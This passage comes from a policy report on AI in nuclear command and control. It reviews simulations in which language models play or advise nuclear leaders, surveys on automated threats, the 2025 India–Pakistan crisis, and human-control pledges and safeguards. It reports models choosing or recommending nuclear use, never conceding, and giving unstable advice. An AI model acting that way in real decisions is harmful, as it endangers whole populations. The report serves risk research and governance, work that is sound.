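The researchers deliberately made the exploit very powerful, and they acknowledge that a real one is unlikely to work so well unless the target network is highly centralised and has few backups. The two states were equal in strength, and players never had to face the enemy's reaction to their first plan. The game is therefore better evidence about how an exploit changes people's plans than about how often a real government would carry them out.

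### Threats that a computer would carry out

The experiments on automation bias suggest that people can trust software too readily. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) examined in *Delegating Destruction* whether people also fear a nuclear threat from a computer more than one from a leader.

The British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

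| Respondents | Thought Russian nuclear use more likely if NATO acted | More willing to back down | Thought accidental use more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No, about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear difference |

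The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Without it, the effect on willingness to back down was too small to distinguish from chance.

The politicians were more inclined to give in to the automated threat, even though they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The sample included only 117 politicians, so the result needs to be replicated. Together, the surveys modestly support the idea that a reckless leader could gain something by automating a nuclear threat.

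The scenario also removes the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that it is real. It tells respondents that British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is switched on. In reality, the other side could not easily check and might think the leader was bluffing. A leader who was not bluffing would be trusting the country's survival to early-warning sensors, and a false alarm like the one over the research rocket in 1995 could trigger a nuclear launch.

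### Language models playing leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The language models played 21 games of up to 40 turns, some against each other and some against copies of themselves. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the change was accidental.

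In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because the levels above that one include two threats of strategic attack that involve no explosion. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's choices to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

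GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it reached the nuclear-use level in every game with one and won 75 per cent of them. In one game it behaved cautiously for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A simulated accident turned the strikes into all-out war. However, the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

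The study, which led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI (Panda and Reddie, 2026, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*), used rules that rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". A model that never made a concession may simply have been responding to the scoring.

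*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of shorter questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

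Less than 2 per cent of each model's responses on escalation recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude's did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of responses recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate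 by up to 8 percentage points, but had no clear effect on most models.

Language can also affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. An officer might add such an instruction just to make the advice easier to check.

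All three studies included GPT-5.2, so they show how much one model's behaviour depends on the test.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Touchent's game, where launching guarantees victory without retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on language and scenario |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 100% of games, by his threshold |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of games, by his threshold |
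| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Under 2% of responses on escalation |

The rows measure slightly different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one strike. Even so, a model can look safe in one test and reckless in another.

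People's judgments also vary. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether experts would agree with themselves more than 43 per cent of the time. In an earlier study, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

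These simulations show how models reason when asked to play or advise leaders. They are relevant to AI advisory tools, but they provide no evidence about whether AI can track a missile launcher or keep a communications link working. Even for advisory tools, the evidence is indirect, because an analyst is more likely to ask for a summary of troop movements than for a decision on nuclear war, and a human would still have to accept the advice. The most useful finding for armed forces is probably that the models' recommendations are unstable, since a staff that asks only once will not notice that the model might have recommended something very different.

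### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and the two countries then fought with aircraft, missiles, artillery and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

Drones are the best-documented of the newer technologies in this conflict. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 of them towards 36 locations in one night, and Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones. Each side had reasons to exaggerate, but neither disputes that both used drones on a large scale.

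India has said more than Pakistan about their use of AI and satellites. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni said in October 2025 that the Indian army had used AI tools to help combine intelligence and build a shared picture of the battlefield. Shortly after the ceasefire, the head of India's space agency said that at least ten satellites were working around the clock for the country's security. Neither statement shows what the technology contributed to any particular decision. Pakistan's air force has described its operations as combining air, cyber and space capabilities, but has disclosed little about its use of AI.

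In July 2025, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the Indian army's deputy chief, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. He said that in hotline talks between the two countries' military operations chiefs, Pakistan said it knew a particular Indian force was ready to act and asked India to pull it back. Pakistan's army chief rejected claims of outside support as factually incorrect. If Singh's account is right, better surveillance may have calmed the crisis by giving Pakistan something specific to negotiate about. But India would also have learned that its preparations were visible, which could have tempted it to act sooner.

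The evidence of cyber attacks mostly shows low-level disruption. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks on Indian websites and networks, and said only 150 succeeded. The Indian government denied reports from Pakistan that hackers had disabled 70 per cent of India's electricity grid. No public evidence shows that either side got into the other's nuclear command network, so the crisis did not test the danger that Schneider and her colleagues studied.

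False information spread widely. Indian television channels falsely reported that India's navy had attacked the port of Karachi. In an AI-altered video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two jets. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated it. Social media users also shared video-game footage as scenes from the fighting.

After India struck Pakistani air bases on 10 May, a rumour spread online that India had also hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The rumour spread mostly as the fighting was ending. If it had spread two days earlier, officials would have had to refute it while missile strikes were still under way.

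Communication between the two armies was patchy. India's military operations chief said he tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart on 7 May and was rebuffed. On 10 May the Pakistani officer called him, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. American officials had also been calling both governments. The United States claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted the two armies had arranged it directly.

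Nuclear signals were just as confusing. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no such meeting had taken place or was planned. One of the air bases India hit, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's arsenal. A political adviser to the prime minister, Rana Sanaullah, later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian cruise missile heading for the base carried a nuclear warhead. This is one politician's account, but it is consistent with the concern about weapons and bases that have both nuclear and conventional roles.

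The available record does not show how much drones and false reports, rather than other causes, affected escalation. Drones probably gave both governments a way to attack without risking more pilots, but they also extended the fighting to many more places. The false reports may have increased public pressure on leaders, though no published account shows that a leader ordered an attack because of one. Pakistan would probably have retaliated for the strikes of 7 May without any of the newer technology, and both sides had strong reasons to stop on 10 May.

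### Why the absence of nuclear war proves little

War games and surveys let researchers change one feature of a crisis and keep the rest the same, but the participants know that nobody will die. In a real crisis the stakes are real, but too many things change at once for researchers to isolate the effect of a drone or a false video. Researchers can run simulations with language models hundreds of thousands of times and measure very precisely how the models behave in them, but repeating a simulation doesn't make it more like a government making decisions.

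The research still lacks a large experiment in which human teams manage a crisis with AI advisers, some of which are wrong. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Such games could measure whether unstable or alarming advice changes what a team does.

None of these methods can measure the probability of nuclear war directly. *Evidence of the unthinkable* quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan as saying there is "no empirical data beyond 1945" about what happens after nuclear use. Many crises since then have ended without nuclear use, which is reassuring, but less so than it seems.

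Suppose there have been 20 serious crises between nuclear-armed states, each with the same independent risk of nuclear use. The chance of getting through all 20 without nuclear use would be about 82 per cent if the risk per crisis was 1 per cent, and about 67 per cent if it was 2 per cent. A clean record is therefore almost as likely at a 2 per cent risk as at 1 per cent, and even a 10 per cent risk would produce one about 12 per cent of the time. The difference becomes important over more crises. Over 100 crises, the chance of at least one nuclear use is about 63 per cent at a 1 per cent risk and about 87 per cent at a 2 per cent risk.

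A new technology could double the danger of each crisis for decades before anyone could tell from the number of wars. A single crisis that ends safely, as the one in May 2025 did, is even weaker evidence, because a crisis with a 50 per cent risk of nuclear use would still end without it half the time.

Payne adds that the record may reflect survivorship bias, since we can study only crises that ended without nuclear war between great powers. The norm against using nuclear weapons may be strong, or it may never have faced enough pressure to break.

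Near misses are more useful for detecting small changes in risk because they happen more often. For example, the United States held conferences about possible missile threats so often in 1979 and 1980 that people would soon have noticed if the rate had doubled. Governments could record how often false AI-produced intelligence reaches a commander, as it did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, and how far preparations go before someone finds the error.

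## What limits have governments accepted?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but none of these promises is a binding treaty. Most don't cover the intelligence, warnings and communications that lead up to the decision, which is where armed forces are adding AI.

### What states have promised

| Commitment | What humans must control | Status |
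|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy that a later president can change |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Almost the same, for "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint political statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Matching sentences in two summaries of a meeting |
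| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of a president's decision | Law, but only a statement of policy |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" | National policy |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation to states |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major" military operations | An American official's account |

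In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials describe how the American policy began. In 2021 a government commission recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed a public promise along those lines. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird, since nobody was planning to use AI that way, and let it through partly because they had more urgent worries.

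France and the United Kingdom joined the United States in a similar statement for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan (2024) write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that the Biden–Xi statement echoes the 2022 one. But the Biden–Xi statement is much shorter and omits the words "informing and executing". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". He still counts it as a success because China rarely publishes the same sentence on nuclear policy as the United States.

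The wording in China's white paper is broader in that it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Beijing has not said which systems are "relevant", and a missile-warning satellite or a chatbot that summarises intercepts is not obviously a weapon system.

US law is narrower than US policy. In the 2025 defence act, Congress said that AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. This provision is a statement of policy that carries no penalty, and it does not mention the information behind the decision. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

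Russia is not publicly known to have made a comparable declaration, though its military authors endorse the principle.

### Votes and summits since late 2025

The broadest demand comes from states without nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying how they would ensure this. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

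Every nuclear-armed state voted against the General Assembly resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). They include China, France and the United Kingdom, whose own promises the resolution quotes approvingly. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

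A companion resolution on military AI in general passed with far more support, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The United States and Russia voted against it. The American delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to a three-day meeting of states and outside groups in Geneva in June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

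NPT members also held a review conference in New York in spring 2026. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), written during the conference, mentions reports of an emerging consensus. A final document needs the agreement of all members and is a political commitment. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty.

The United States and China made more visible progress, though how much is unclear. After a summit in Beijing in May, President Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his own statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

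In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also created a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

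Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In a war like the one with Iran, the first statement would require a person to take part in choosing each of several hundred targets a day, while one person's order to start the war might satisfy the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

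Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen at their first three-way talks. The Associated Press, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), says the meeting might become "a quickly forgotten photo op".

### Where the promises stop

The difference between the American and the US–Chinese wording is easiest to see by applying both to particular pieces of software.

| What the AI does | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | "Informing and executing" decisions |
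|---|---|---|
| Launches a missile without a human order | Covered | Covered |
| Checks whether a launch order is genuine | Not covered | Covered |
| Judges whether missiles are on their way | Not covered | Covered |
| Summarises intercepts about missile launchers | Not covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Picks conventional targets near a nuclear base | Not covered | Not covered |

This is one reading of the words, and governments could interpret them differently, especially "critical." A summary that an adviser reads two days before a crisis might shape what the adviser later tells the President, even if no one would have called it critical at the time. The last row also matters because such a strike could cause inadvertent escalation.

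Even full coverage would be a modest safeguard, because a state could keep its promise and still act on a false report, as the United States nearly did with the Chinese ship. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control amounts to when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders can't manage them without it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, also sees a growing consensus about the launch decision, but in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) he calls the subject "Even More Complicated Than You Think".

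Another gap appears after the first nuclear weapon explodes. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision, but he expects that AI will probably make many decisions once a nuclear war has begun, possibly including further launches. That would be hard to reconcile with a policy that applies "in all cases".

Vaddi raises a related puzzle in which a president approves a single option, destroying an enemy's mobile missiles, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the launchers. A human has made the main decision, but software has made all the smaller ones. The United States has no such autonomy in its nuclear delivery systems today. McGuire would support a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. He doubts that such weapons would add much military value, so this seems one of the easier rules to accept.

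### Why officials reject a ban on AI in nuclear command

A ban on AI throughout NC3 would close most of these gaps, but McGuire calls the idea "profoundly wrong". He thinks AI will greatly improve early warning and detection, and Vaddi adds that faster analysis might give a president more time. During a nuclear war, AI could also help track which targets had been destroyed, a task that would overwhelm a human staff.

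Sun, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban "unrealistic" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* and wants China and the United States to consider the potential benefits.

There are also practical objections. Negotiators would have to distinguish AI from the automatic filtering that warning systems already use. A state that gave up using AI to defend its nuclear networks would still face attackers who use AI to find flaws in them.

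These are good arguments against a total ban, but they don't justify every use. They are strongest for software that filters sensor data, where people can compare the result with the raw feed, and weakest for software that recommends what to do. Vaddi suggests that the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons if AI-guided conventional weapons could destroy mobile launchers. But the country that owns those launchers would probably see a greater US ability to strike first, and become more willing to strike first itself.

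### The trouble with inspecting software

Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could inspect the other's missile bases and count warheads. Inspectors cannot count AI in the same way, because the same computer can run a maintenance program one day and a launch recommendation program the next.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. A state could give inspectors a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a program, and let them recompute it a year later. If even one character of the program had changed, the two hashes would almost certainly differ. But the hash would not reveal what the program does, or whether the command centre had switched to another one. Inspectors would need the program's code and access to the building to learn that, and no government is likely to show a rival the flaws in its nuclear command system.

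So the measures that a state can take alone, or check from its own side, have the best prospects.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of everything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and the Navy later put coded locks on its missile submarines. Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

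The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to hold new reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. AI may undermine both assumptions. A thorough review would follow a warning from the sensor to the President, list every program that changes it on the way, and then feed in false data to see who notices. Such a review might have caught the faulty NORAD chip of 1980 before it caused false alarms.

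Such a review could prevent false alarms and badly designed procedures at home. It needs no foreign inspectors, but a rival that cannot read the results has little reason to feel safer. The main obstacles are secrecy and gaps in expertise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that developers of advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

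### A promise not to hack nuclear command

Nuclear-armed states could agree to stay out of each other's command networks. This would make it less likely that a government mistakes espionage for the start of an attack.

American and Chinese experts have discussed the problem for years in unofficial talks. Jiang (2026) writes that they called for attention to it, but that neither government's policies reflected their points. The two countries trust each other very little on cyber security.

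A state can watch its own networks for violations of a promise not to break into them, but it cannot check most promises about software this way. If it detects 30 per cent of intrusions, a rival that broke in ten times would have only about a 3 per cent chance of going undetected every time (0.7 to the power of 10), but a single careful intrusion would probably go undetected. Finding an intruder could also be more alarming after a promise than before it, because the rival would have had some reason to break its word.

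Negotiators would have to agree on what is off limits. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those installations every January. A list of nuclear command networks would help hackers find targets. Without a list, disputes would be likely over what the agreement covers, particularly commercial satellite internet, which Jiang says has blurred the boundary between space and cyber security.

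Intelligence agencies have a strong reason to object to a broad promise to stay out of nuclear command networks, since they would lose a way of learning whether an attack is coming. So do military planners who hope to disrupt an enemy's retaliation. A promise to leave alone only the links that carry launch orders would require them to give up less and might be a more realistic start, although a state still could not be sure which links those were.

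### Separate networks

If nuclear and conventional forces used different satellites, radars and data centres, an enemy could attack the conventional systems without threatening nuclear command. The United States is moving partly in this direction. When it replaces its hardened communications satellites, it plans to put much of their tactical traffic on other satellites.

Warning satellites are harder to separate into nuclear and conventional systems, because a sensor that detects a nuclear missile will also detect a conventional one. A state could buy a set for each role, but finance ministries would object to the cost of a second set, and commanders to ignoring useful data.

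Rivals could not easily check a claim of separation either, because they can see a satellite but not whose messages it carries. A government might be tempted to protect a conventional satellite by labeling it as one that carries nuclear command messages. If others suspected this, the label would stop protecting the satellites that really did carry them. Schneider's work suggests that honest labels could also help an enemy that wanted to attack nuclear command.

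### Standards for AI-made intelligence

The near-boarding of the Chinese ship is the best argument for standards on provenance and software testing. Governments could adopt these standards without a treaty, and could use them to stop a false report before it reached commanders.

Outside auditors could check compliance without reading every report. If 5 per cent of reports contained a serious error, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one report in 1,000 contained such an error, auditors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Audits are therefore better suited to finding sloppy work than rare mistakes, which matter most for nuclear warning.

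Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. Commanders who want speed are likely to resist the extra work. Governments may also worry that opponents could learn from published error rates which sensors or languages the software handles poorly. A report could list what the AI is used for and who checked it but omit the error rates.

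### Notification of incidents

Since 1971, an agreement between Washington and Moscow has required each to notify the other immediately of unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule could cover AI errors. If a software fault caused one side's bombers to start their engines, that government could explain the error before the other side reacted.

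China is not a party to that agreement, so the new US–Chinese channel could be valuable. Chatham House recommended in May that the two governments add AI-caused emergencies to their crisis protocols and exercises. Exercises matter because a government can receive a warning and fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway told Russia about its research rocket weeks before the 1995 launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

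No state can verify that its rival reports every incident, and each has reasons to keep quiet. A state that admits a fault in its warning system reveals that the system may miss an attack. The Pentagon would not discuss the Chinese ship case even after journalists had revealed it, so Washington probably would not have called Beijing about it at the time. States could more easily begin with incidents the other side can already see, such as aircraft taking off, because explaining those would not mean admitting a hidden fault.

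### Firebreaks and working-level talks

Kimball's September 2026 proposals include talks on automated "firebreaks", technical barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. One version might be a simple program that lets AI raise a warning but blocks it from changing alert levels or sending orders. A person could still act on a mistaken warning. Engineers would need to show that the barrier could not block a genuine order, and a rival could not confirm that the barrier was switched on.

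He also wants a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control, and an end to plans for prompt retaliation. Ending these plans would probably reduce the danger from false warnings more than any rule about AI, because it would leave time to discover a mistake. It is also the hardest change to obtain, because planners who depend on missile silos fear losing them, and China appears to be moving towards launching on warning.

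In May, CNAS (2026) proposed moving the US–Chinese discussion to the working level, where experts could define what human control means in practice. Sun suggests that such talks break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into individual steps and identify the risks of using AI at each one. He would also extend human control to other strategic weapons, although he admits that their definition needs more discussion. The talks could begin without either government revealing how its present systems work. The experts could go through the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, whose main details are already public, and ask at each step whether they would want a person, a fixed rule or a trained model to decide.
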